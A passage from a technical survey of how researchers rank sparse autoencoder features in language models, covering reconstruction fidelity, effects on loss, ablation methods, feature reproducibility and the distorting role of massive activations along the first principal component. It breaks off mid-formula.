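# Reconstruction fidelity and behavioral relevance as criteria for which learned features matter

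## Learned features and the four ways of ranking them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the numbers inside a neural network, along with its inputs and outputs, to learn how it computes those outputs. Much of the work since 2023 relies on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits the internal state of a large one into "features". Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as apostrophes or legal terms. The SAE for a big model can have millions of features, far more than anyone can study, so researchers have to choose. They can favor the features that contribute most to rebuilding the model's internal state (reconstruction fidelity), the ones that change what the model does (behavioral relevance), or the ones that make sense to a reader. These criteria often select different features, which matters to anyone who wants to know why a model misbehaved.

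### Activations and superposition

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. The model's designers choose the vector's length, d, which is 512 in Pythia-70M, a small research model, and in the thousands in large models. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. SAEs often take their activations from this stream.

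Reading an activation one number (one "neuron") at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper Anthropic first released in 2024, defines as a layer of dimension n representing many more than n features. Each concept gets its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap.

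*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a simple example in which three colors are stored in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and red is measured by projecting the activation onto the red arrow. Pure red gives 1. Pure green gives −0.5 when it should give 0, which can be fixed by setting negative readings to zero. But when red and green appear together, each reads as only 0.5. The scheme therefore works as long as concepts rarely coincide, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that barely overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two features stored in a single dimension. As the features get rarer, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear readout loses at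 least half the variance of each.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even in a network with enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and that SAE-like methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. They also collect evidence that some concepts aren't represented by a single direction. Any ranking of an SAE's features is therefore a ranking of estimates of what the model uses.

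### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, one can try to learn the stock. The encoder half of an SAE turns the activation x into a long list of strengths z, one per feature:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a learned matrix, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder half then adds the features back up:

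x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b

Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is its strength on this token, and x̂ is the reconstruction. A feature "fires" when its strength is above zero. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and whatever the dictionary fails to capture, x − x̂, is the remainder. (Papers often call a feature a "latent" and its strength its "activation", which invites confusion with x.)

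The usual training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

or the squared length of the remainder plus a penalty on the total strength, with λ setting the balance. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this form in early work on language models. Without the penalty, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE could rebuild its input without separating anything. Researchers usually also hold each direction at length one. Otherwise the SAE could halve the strengths and double the directions, which would cut the penalty and leave x̂ exactly as it was.

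As a side effect, the penalty lowers strengths even where a feature is plainly present. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this by replacing the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Among other variants, JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each feature, and BatchTopK pools the allowance of k features per token across a batch, so some tokens get more features than others.

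None of these losses contains a term for the model's predictions or for whether a person can understand the features. Researchers hope to get both as by-products of sparse reconstruction. Gao and colleagues state that better reconstruction at a given sparsity is not the end goal. They note that with unlimited features and k = 1, a dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly by covering the space with directions, without explaining anything.

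### Editing activations and measuring the result

In most tests of behavior, researchers change an activation partway through the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the new predictions with the originals. Two measures of the difference are very common.

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of next-token probabilities, here the ones before and after the edit. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. An edit that shifts probability from one wrong token to another therefore makes the KL divergence positive but leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. An edit can also lower the cross-entropy, if the feature was making the model's predictions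 worse on that text.

The coarsest edit replaces the whole activation with its reconstruction. For example, Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. This edit removes everything the SAE fails to reconstruct, so it tests the dictionary as a whole.

Ablation targets a single feature or a chosen group, and it comes in several kinds:

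- Zero ablation sets the strength to zero. Cunningham and colleagues did this to a feature that fires on apostrophes, and the main result was a lower score for "s" as the next token.
- Mean ablation sets the strength to its average over some reference prompts. If the apostrophe feature fires at 5 on this token and averages 0.1, its strength becomes 0.1.
- Patching takes the strength from another prompt. Cunningham and colleagues used a sentence in which Alice gives Bob a snack and a copy with Vanessa in Bob's place. They moved the strengths of selected features from the Vanessa run into the Bob run, then used KL divergence to see how close the predictions came to the Vanessa version. When the other prompt is a random one, the usual name is resample ablation.

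A component's measured importance depends on the value that replaces it during ablation. Zero is an arbitrary choice, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two kinds of damage, the loss of real information and the insertion of false information by the replacement value. For each component of GPT-2 small, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm to performance on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, that harm was 11% of the harm from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resampling. Most of the importance measured by zero ablation was thus an artifact of the replacement value. The replacement value also changed the order of the components. The rank correlation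 with an ablation that used matched prompts was 0.59 for zero ablation and 0.83 for mean ablation.

Those components were attention heads and MLP blocks, and this problem probably affects SAE features less. Most features are zero on most tokens, so zero is a normal value for them. A rare feature's average over ordinary text is also close to zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation give nearly the same result. But if the average comes from prompts that all activate the feature about equally, mean ablation changes almost nothing, which makes an important feature look unimportant.

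Researchers must also decide what to do with the remainder, the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, keep it by changing one feature's contribution and leaving the rest of the original activation alone. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ablate the feature inside the reconstruction and compare the result with the same model running on the full reconstruction. They therefore measure how important the feature is to a model that is already working from an imperfect copy of the activation.

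Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes the activation x to x + αm·d, where d is the direction, m is a scale such as the feature's maximum strength, and α is an adjustable multiplier. Increasing α for a "cake" feature should make the model write about cake. Unlike zero ablation, which has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive, steering can change the activation on any token.

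### Four criteria for choosing among millions

Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, for GPT-4, had 16 million features, about 7% of them "dead", meaning that they never fired in 10 million tokens. Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million, of which 12 million were alive. At one minute per feature, a person working full time would need more than a century to examine the GPT-4 dictionary. Language models can examine features faster, but Wang and colleagues still had theirs examine only 1,000 from each dictionary of roughly 16,000. Researchers therefore have to choose which features to examine, and a poor rule for choosing can leave out the useful ones.

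Guo and colleagues give an illustrative example, which they picked after the main analysis. Google's Gemma-2-9B model continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked the model's features with a statistical method for finding those whose strengths vary with the answer. Zero-ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. With "Turkish" as the correct next word, this second ablation lowered the loss from 1.05 to 0.91.

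Four criteria cover most of the rankings in use:

- Contribution to reconstruction is how much the remainder grows when the sum omits the feature. It fits the question, "Which features make up this activation?"
- Effect on the model's loss is how much the cross-entropy rises when the reconstruction goes into the model without the feature. The question here is which features the model needs for predicting text in general.
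- Causal influence on a chosen output is how much ablating or steering the feature changes one particular result, such as the probability of "Turkish". This is the criterion for asking what drives a given behavior.
- Meaningfulness to people is how well a person, or a language model standing in for one, can describe what makes the feature fire. It addresses the question of which features anyone can understand.

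Ranking features by their causal influence on a chosen output is the only one of the four methods that requires a researcher to name a behavior in advance. This helps when the misbehavior is already known, but makes the method hard to use when the misbehavior is unknown.

### Scores for dictionaries and scores for features

Each criterion has two versions, one for a single feature and one for a whole dictionary, and papers often switch between them.

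| Criterion | One feature | Whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Growth of the remainder without the feature | Share of the activations' variance left unexplained |
| Model's loss | Rise in cross-entropy after ablating the feature | Rise in cross-entropy after patching in the reconstruction |
| Chosen output | Change in that output after ablating or steering | Average steering success over a sample of features |
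| Meaningfulness | How well a description predicts where the feature fires | Average of that score over a sample of features |

For reconstruction and loss, the feature scores don't add up to the dictionary's score, because features overlap and can cancel one another. Delisle and Tan report dictionaries for GPT-2 that explain 99.6% of the variance, but in which removing one feature can raise the model's perplexity (the exponential of its cross-entropy) by 17%. No one could predict that increase, or find the feature, from the 99.6% figure. For the other two criteria, the dictionary's score is an average, which hides how much individual features differ.

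Wang and colleagues trained 90 dictionaries on three models and gave each one an average label score (how well descriptions predict firing) and an average steering score. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30 on Kendall's scale, which means that, leaving ties aside, the dictionary with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs. They conclude that "more interpretable features generally translate into better steering utility", but they correlated average scores for whole dictionaries, not scores for individual features. Among dictionaries of similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero, so some of the overall correlation may come from sparsity affecting both scores.

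Their follow-up result has the same limit. They selected features by how much amplifying them changed the next-token probabilities. Across dictionaries, the correlation between average label score and the percentage by which this selection improved steering was about −0.07. That does not show whether, among the selected features, the well-labeled ones steer worse.

Suppose dictionary A beats dictionary B on both averages. Within each dictionary, the features with the clearest labels could still be ones that fire on a single punctuation mark and have no steering effect, while features with vaguer labels have strong ones. The correlation would then be positive across dictionaries but negative across the features within each one.

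Even when metrics rank whole dictionaries, how well they agree depends on which dictionaries are compared. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how similarly a set of quality metrics ranked the same dictionaries. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for four dictionaries with deliberately large differences, but 0.08 for four variants of a single design. To find out whether features with clear labels also tend to steer strongly, a researcher has to score the features of one dictionary on both label clarity and steering strength.

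## Ranking by contribution to reconstruction

Scoring a feature by how much the reconstruction error grows without it takes the least compute of the four methods, because it needs only the SAE and some stored activations.

### The formula

Let r be the remainder, x − x̂, on one token. Leaving out a feature with strength z and direction d removes zd from the reconstruction, so the remainder becomes r + zd. Because d has length one, the squared error changes by

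‖r + zd‖² − ‖r‖² = z² + 2z(d·r)

The dot product d·r is the amount of the remainder that lies along the feature's direction. Averaging the whole expression over many tokens gives the feature's contribution to reconstruction.

The term 2z(d·r) accounts for error in the feature's strength. With everything else fixed, the best strength is z + d·r. If the encoder sets the strength to this value, d·r is zero and the contribution is z². If it sets the strength to more than twice this value, the contribution is negative, and the reconstruction would be better without the feature. The penalty in the original SAE loss lowers strengths, so at the minimum of that loss, d·r equals λ/2 for every firing feature and the contribution is z² + λz.

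In the simplest case the directions are orthogonal and there is no remainder. The average then runs over z² alone, with zeros wherever the feature is silent:

contribution = firing rate × mean squared strength when firing

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, call this average of z² a feature's energy. A comma feature that fires on 5% of tokens at strength 3 would contribute 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. A feature for a rare and worrying topic that fires on one token in 100,000 at strength 20 would contribute 0.004. The comma feature scores more than a hundred times higher, even though the rare feature is much stronger when it fires. Doubling the strength quadruples the score, but the comma feature fires 5,000 times as often, which outweighs the difference in strength.

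Training minimizes the same squared error, so an SAE can fail to learn rare features before any ranking takes place. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with firing rates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. They trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and TopK recovered 43%, in every case mostly the frequent ones. The firing rates explain much of this result. The most frequent tenth of the directions accounts for about 63% of all firings, so an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing nearly all the rare directions.

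### Overlapping directions

The directions in real dictionaries overlap. Suppose a "contracts" feature and a "legal terms" feature both fire at strength 5, the cosine between their directions is 0.9, and the full reconstruction is exact. Leaving out either feature raises the squared error by 25. Leaving out both raises it by 25 + 25 + 2 × 0.9 × 25 = 95, nearly twice the sum of the separate increases. Suvorikova and colleagues give the general formula, in which the energy of the summed features equals the sum of their energies plus, for each pair, twice the average product of their strengths times the cosine between their directions.

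The score also assumes that the other features' strengths stay fixed. If the strength of "legal terms" could be adjusted after "contracts" was removed, it would make up for most of the loss, and the score would fall from 25 to 25 × (1 − 0.9²) = 4.75. In general, if strengths can take any value, the refitted score is z² times the squared distance from d to the nearest combination of the other firing features. A researcher who wants to know how much of the activation a feature accounts for can use the simple score. The refitted score is better for finding out whether the feature supplies anything the others couldn't, but it requires solving a small least-squares problem for every firing feature on every token.

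When two features overlap negatively, each can get a high score even though neither contributes much to the reconstruction. If the cosine is −0.8, leaving out either feature still raises the error by 25, but leaving out both raises it by only 10, because most of what each feature adds cancels the other. This happens in real dictionaries, among the highest-ranked features.

### What good reconstruction leaves open

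Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't determine the features. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give a short proof for a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity rule. Let the columns of a matrix W be orthonormal directions, so that the strengths are z = Wᵀx and the reconstruction is WWᵀx. Now rotate the dictionary with any orthogonal matrix Q, giving W′ = WQ. Since QQᵀ is the identity,

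W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Every reconstruction stays the same, but the strengths become z′ = Qᵀz. With two features and a 45-degree rotation, strengths of (5, 0) become roughly (3.5, 3.5) in absolute value. The contributions change from 25 and 0 to 12.5 and 12.5, so their total is the same but the two features now tie.

A classifier that uses all the strengths does equally well before and after the rotation, because its weights can be rotated to match. One that uses only a few strengths may do much worse. Gupte and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Pythia-160M on its own output for five generations and adapted the original SAE to each new model. The adaptation largely restored reconstruction. Classifiers using all the features also recovered, but those using only the best one, two or five features still did worse than in a control model trained on real text. In Gemma-2-2B the effect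 varied by layer and by metric, so good reconstruction can hide this damage, but the damage doesn't always occur.

Sparsity rules out many of these rotations. In the example, the original dictionary uses one feature at strength 5, while the rotated one needs two features with a total strength of 7.1. A penalty on total strength therefore favors the original, and a TopK rule with k = 1 excludes the two-feature reconstruction. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for uniqueness in terms of a dictionary's "spark". The spark is the smallest number of the dictionary's directions that are linearly dependent. If it is greater than 2m, no activation has two different exact reconstructions that each use at most m features, because subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2m directions that combine to zero, fewer than the spark allows.

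The guarantee applies to exact reconstructions from a fixed dictionary, but real SAEs reconstruct inexactly and must also learn the dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without additional assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. If their activations also stay in a fixed ratio, a single feature for their sum is sparser than two correct ones.

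Groups of features confined to a few dimensions fail the spark condition badly. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3, which is enough for uniqueness only when one feature fires at a time. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested 80 artificial features spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to one plane. SAEs trained from different random starting points (seeds) found the 80 nearly every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

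They also trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, identical except for the seed, and counted a feature as reappearing if another run contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features mostly lay in a region of activation space that was similar from run to run, which suggests that the SAEs had learned different axes for the same region. Better reconstruction didn't make features more stable. Raising k from 32 to 80 increased the variance explained from 86% to 90%, but it also increased the fraction of unstable features from 5% to 12%.

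*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would produce approximately the same dictionary and strengths, apart from the order and sign of the features. The GPT-2 dictionaries are far from meeting this standard, although half of their features nearly meet it.

Reconstruction fidelity distinguishes a trained dictionary from a random one, but it can be nearly as high when the directions are only partly learned. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in which each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. These explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for a normal SAE. The constraint still left room for learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned one. The small gap is therefore weaker evidence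 against fidelity than it would be if the directions were fully random. When they froze the directions at their starting values, the SAEs explained 58% of the variance.

### One direction with almost all the variance

The usual fidelity score for a whole dictionary is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation, and the "variance explained" is 1 − FVU. The score weights every direction by its variance, which is harmless if the variance is reasonably spread out. But in the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan examined, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance.

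PC1's large share of the variance comes from massive activations, which are enormous values that early layers write into a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. These positions then attract attention from later tokens. In GPT-2, 1.4% of tokens have massive activations. Excluding the first position of each text reduces PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

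Any error vector splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU = w × FVU(along PC1) + (1 − w) × FVU(outside PC1)

SAEs reconstruct the first principal component (PC1) almost perfectly, so nearly all of the variance they leave unexplained lies outside it. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside PC1 is therefore roughly the reported FVU divided by 1 − w, where w is PC1's share of the total variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888% and the reported FVU is 0.037%, so the SAE leaves about 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained (0.00037 / 0.00112), even though it explains 99.96% of the total.

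| Model | Variance on PC1 | Reported FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

Anyone comparing the reported scores would pick Qwen's dictionary as the best of these by a wide margin. Outside PC1 it is the worst.

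The weight on PC1 is partly justified, because the models' predictions depend on that component. When Delisle and Tan replaced it with its overall average, GPT-2's cross-entropy rose from 3.93 to 4.73. When they instead used the average for each token's position in the text, the loss barely changed (3.929 to 3.933), so in GPT-2 the component carries almost no information beyond position. In Qwen, even the position averages raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so the component carries more information there.

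### Why the top-ranked features fail to recur

One feature pointing along PC1 would be enough to rebuild it, at least while the component keeps the same sign. TopK SAEs usually spread the work over dozens, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Their proof that this costs nothing uses two features. Let v be the PC1 direction, u any direction perpendicular to it, and a the amount of PC1 to rebuild. Take

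d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u  and  d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

and give each a strength of a/(2 cos θ). The u parts cancel and the sum is exactly av. This works for any angle θ short of 90 degrees and any choice of u, so there are infinitely many perfect solutions. The TopK loss contains only the squared error and can't tell them apart. A penalty on total strength can: the pair needs a total of a/cos θ, while a single feature along v needs only a.

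If one feature of the pair is left out and there is no remainder, the formula at the start of the section gives a squared error of z² = a²/(4 cos² θ). When cos² θ is 0.1, this is 2.5a². Leaving out both features removes the whole PC1 component but gives an error of only a². The error is larger with one feature left out because nothing cancels the other feature's u part, which adds a large, meaningless vector to the activation.

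This explains why tiles also dominate rankings by ablation. Delisle and Tan took the 50 highest-ranked features in GPT-2 and, one feature at a time, removed all or part of its contribution. Removing the whole contribution raised the loss by 4.83 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), summed over the 50 separate ablations. Removing only the part outside PC1, which leaves the rebuilt PC1 intact, raised it by 4.71, and removing only the part along PC1 raised it by 0.06. Nearly all of the apparent importance therefore came from disrupting the cancellation among the parts outside PC1. When they removed a wider group of 455 features aligned with PC1 together, the loss rose by only 2.39 nats.

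The same freedom makes tiles irreproducible. Another training run can produce a different u, and if the two directions are perpendicular, the cosine between corresponding tiles is cos² θ, or 0.1 in the example. Delisle and Tan used the same cutoff of 0.7 as Gerasimov and colleagues and found that on average 47 of GPT-2's top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Tiles made up about 1% of the features in each dictionary, and almost none recurred.

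These rankings used ablation, but the problem also affects the reconstruction score. A separate experiment used crosscoders trained on Pythia-1.4B activations. Crosscoders are SAEs that reconstruct two sets of activations from one shared list of features. When the features were ranked by the contribution formula, only 2–4% of the top 50 recurred.

Those results seem to conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that stable features account for most of the reconstruction. They removed random groups of stable features and groups of unstable ones four times as large, to make up for the unstable features' lower firing rates (0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44%). Removing the stable features hurt both the variance explained and the model's loss far more. But their result applies to typical features, and the tiles are a few dozen extreme ones. Delisle and Tan also found that importance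 and reproducibility go together over whole dictionaries, though weakly, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19. In GPT-2, 60% of the top 300 features recur and 46% of the top 150, but only 6% of the top 50, which are the ones people who rank features tend to look at.

### Taking the dominant direction out

Delisle and Tan propose a remedy they call bypass, which subtracts the PC1 component from every activation, trains the SAE on what is left, and adds the component back before the reconstruction enters the model. For an existing dictionary, a simpler filter drops from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01, which excludes between 0.7% and 3.9% of the live features. The table shows the percentage of features that recurred in another run.

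| Model | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, filtered | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 95 | 99.5 |
| GPT-2 | 47 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63 | 6 | 90 | 92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58 | 87 | 96 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58 | 92 | 92 | 94.5 |

Bypass also improved reconstruction. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 available features for directions aligned with PC1. Bypass reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models, and it reduced the patched-in loss by 44% in Qwen and by 1–11% in the others. Bypass carries one extra number per token, the PC1 component. Cutting the SAE to 63 features to compensate kept 99% of Qwen's gain in reconstruction and 68–80% of the gain in three other models.

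Reproducible features may not affect a model's behavior, so Delisle and Tan also tested whether the new rankings found features that do. They picked five features from each ranking's top 50 and replaced their strengths with those from a sentence whose subject differed in number, to try to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". With features from the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With the filtered ranking, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases. Doubling the size of the edit raised those rates to 49%, 73% and 47%, while the rate for the original ranking stayed below 1%. In Pythia-160M, the edit failed with every ranking, even though the filter had made the top 50 reproducible.

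The filtered features score much lower on the old measure. In GPT-2, ablating one of the top 50 now raises the loss by 0.013 nats on average, down from 0.097, which is probably closer to how much a single feature contributes to the model's performance. Neither fix makes the dictionary as a whole more reproducible. With bypass, between 44% and 68% of all features recur, about the same as before.

Some models and dictionaries don't have this problem. The two Gemma models, which have the least variance on PC1, had highly reproducible top features, and the agreement edit worked in about 65% of cases in Gemma-2-2B whichever ranking supplied the features. In Pythia-1.4B the problem disappears at the final layer, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance. Older ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation strength had top-50 recurrence of 95–100% in all eight models tested. Adding a small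 penalty of this kind to GPT-2's TopK SAE raised recurrence from 6% to 95% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%. This made the ranking repeatable, but most of the top 50 features were still partly aligned with PC1.

For publicly released dictionaries, the ratio of FVU outside PC1 to total FVU depends heavily on preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every activation to the same length before encoding, and the ratio is only 1.03 on the rescaled activations but 10.9 on the original ones. The median ratio is about 2.1 for Google's Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope it is about 99 if the test data include the extreme activations that its developers removed before training, and close to 1 otherwise. A published figure for variance explained therefore means little without the share of variance on PC1 and the rule for excluding tokens.

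### Where the criterion is useful

Reconstruction is the only one of the four criteria that accounts for the whole activation. It shows how much of the activation the dictionary misses, which matters for audits because no ranking of features can reveal anything in that part. It can also show when a dictionary has gone out of date. As Gupte and colleagues trained Pythia-160M on its own output, the original SAE's reconstructions grew steadily worse relative to those in the control model. A developer who keeps training a model after fitting an SAE could check for the same drift with almost no extra work.

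The score takes little compute for individual features too. One matrix multiplication gives d·r for every feature on a token, and the strengths are already available, so a single pass over stored activations ranks the whole dictionary. Exact ablation requires running the rest of the model again for each feature. With millions of features, a sensible compromise is to use the reconstruction score to discard those that contribute almost nothing on the text of interest, then run the slower tests on the rest.

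Choosing which text to measure on can also avoid the bias toward frequent features. Suvorikova and colleagues compute energies separately for each context, such as documents on one topic. If the rare feature from the earlier example fires on 20% of tokens in a set of suspicious transcripts, its contribution there is 0.2 × 400 = 80, far above the comma feature's 0.45. The researcher has to choose the transcripts but doesn't have to specify which output went wrong or have a theory of why.

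The score doesn't measure whether the model uses a feature. Later layers may make no use of a large component of the activation and depend heavily on a small one, so some researchers train SAEs to preserve the model's output as well as the activation.

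## Ranking by effect on the model's loss

Researchers test whether the later layers depend on a feature by removing it and running those layers. They usually measure the effect using the model's loss on ordinary text.

### The procedure

The measurement takes three kinds of run over the same text:

1. Run the model as usual and record its average cross-entropy, L(x).
2. Replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction on every token, run the later layers, and record L(x̂). The rise, L(x̂) − L(x), is the dictionary's patched-in loss.
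3. Leave one feature out of the reconstruction, run the later layers again, and record L(x̂ − zd). The feature's score is L(x̂ − zd) − L(x̂).

Suppose the original loss is 3.00 nats, the reconstruction raises it to 3.15, and leaving out a feature for closing brackets raises it further to 3.17. The patched-in loss, which is the increase caused by the reconstruction, is then 0.15 nats. The feature's score is the further increase from leaving it out, 0.02 nats. The same steps work with KL divergence from the original run's predictions.

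To avoid repeating step 3 for every feature, some researchers ablate features in groups. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) measures the KL divergence after zeroing the m features with the largest strengths, then subtracts the KL divergence of the full reconstruction. A group's score can't be divided neatly among its features because of the same overlap and cancellation that put irreproducible features at the top of GPT-2's ablation ranking.

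### Loss recovered

A rise of 0.15 nats is hard to judge on its own, so many papers convert it to a fraction:

loss recovered = 1 − (L(x̂) − L(x)) ÷ (L(0) − L(x))

L(0) is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect reconstruction gets 1, and one no better than zeros gets 0.

It is very easy to score well on this scale, because zeroing the residual stream removes nearly everything the model has computed about the text and so makes L(0) very large. If the original loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12, an SAE that raises it to 3 still recovers 90% of the difference, even though it multiplies the model's perplexity by 2.7.

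Gao and colleagues report that their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss. They prefer to measure how much pretraining compute a model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstruction. The result was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. This measure is much easier to interpret, but it requires a curve of loss against compute for the model's family, which outside researchers rarely have for commercial models.

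Because scores crowd near the top of the scale, different dictionaries can also look alike. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations. The loss recovered with the least data was close to that with the most. But in one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million activations closely matched a feature in the 500-million dictionary, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. An SAE can therefore have a high loss recovered even if more data would replace most of its features.

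### What to do with the remainder

Step 3 leaves out the remainder r. Keeping it gives L(x − zd) − L(x), with the unmodified model as the baseline. Mixing the two, as in L(x̂ − zd) − L(x), adds the same amount, the whole dictionary's patched-in loss, to every feature's score. This doesn't change the order, but the bracket feature would score 0.17 and look almost as important as a feature whose true score was several times higher.

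Keeping the remainder, the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, can change the ranking. If the encoder underestimates a feature's strength, part of the concept ends up in the remainder. Later layers can still use that part when the feature is removed from the original activation. The reconstruction doesn't contain it, so the feature scores higher when it is removed from there.

Keeping the remainder is better for questions about the model as it actually runs, while working inside the reconstruction is better for questions about an explanation built only from features, because such an explanation doesn't cover what the remainder does.

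### Why equal errors have unequal costs

Squared error counts every direction equally, but the later layers don't. Let e be a small change to the activation on one token. The KL divergence is zero when e is zero and can never be negative, so it has no slope at that point, and its first nonzero term is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe

F is a square matrix with one row and column for each number in the activation. For a direction u of length one, uᵀFu is the model's sensitivity along u. Statisticians call F the Fisher information matrix, and the later layers determine it:

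F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here p is the list of next-token probabilities, and J gives how much each token's logit (its score before normalization) changes with each number in the activation. Sensitivity is low along directions that don't affect the later layers, and along directions that change only the logits of very unlikely next tokens.

If F is a multiple of the identity matrix, the direction of an error doesn't matter and the KL divergence is proportional to squared error. Otherwise, errors of the same length can produce very different KL divergences. For an error of length 1, the approximation gives 0.005 nats along a direction with sensitivity 0.01 and 5 nats along a direction with sensitivity 10. The approximation is inaccurate for a change as large as 5 nats, but the true KL divergence would still be far higher than 0.005. Training an SAE on squared error penalizes both errors equally.

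Sparsity doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of firing features even though each is better than the other for some linear readout. For example, two SAEs might each rebuild the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), using one feature for each activation. SAE A rebuilds the first at half its length and the second perfectly, and SAE B does the reverse. Both have a total squared error of 0.25. If the later layers read only the first number, B gives them the correct value for both activations, but A gives them 0.5 instead of 1 for the first.

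The same approximation gives a formula for a feature's score. With the remainder kept, removing the feature costs

½z² dᵀFd

and inside the reconstruction it costs

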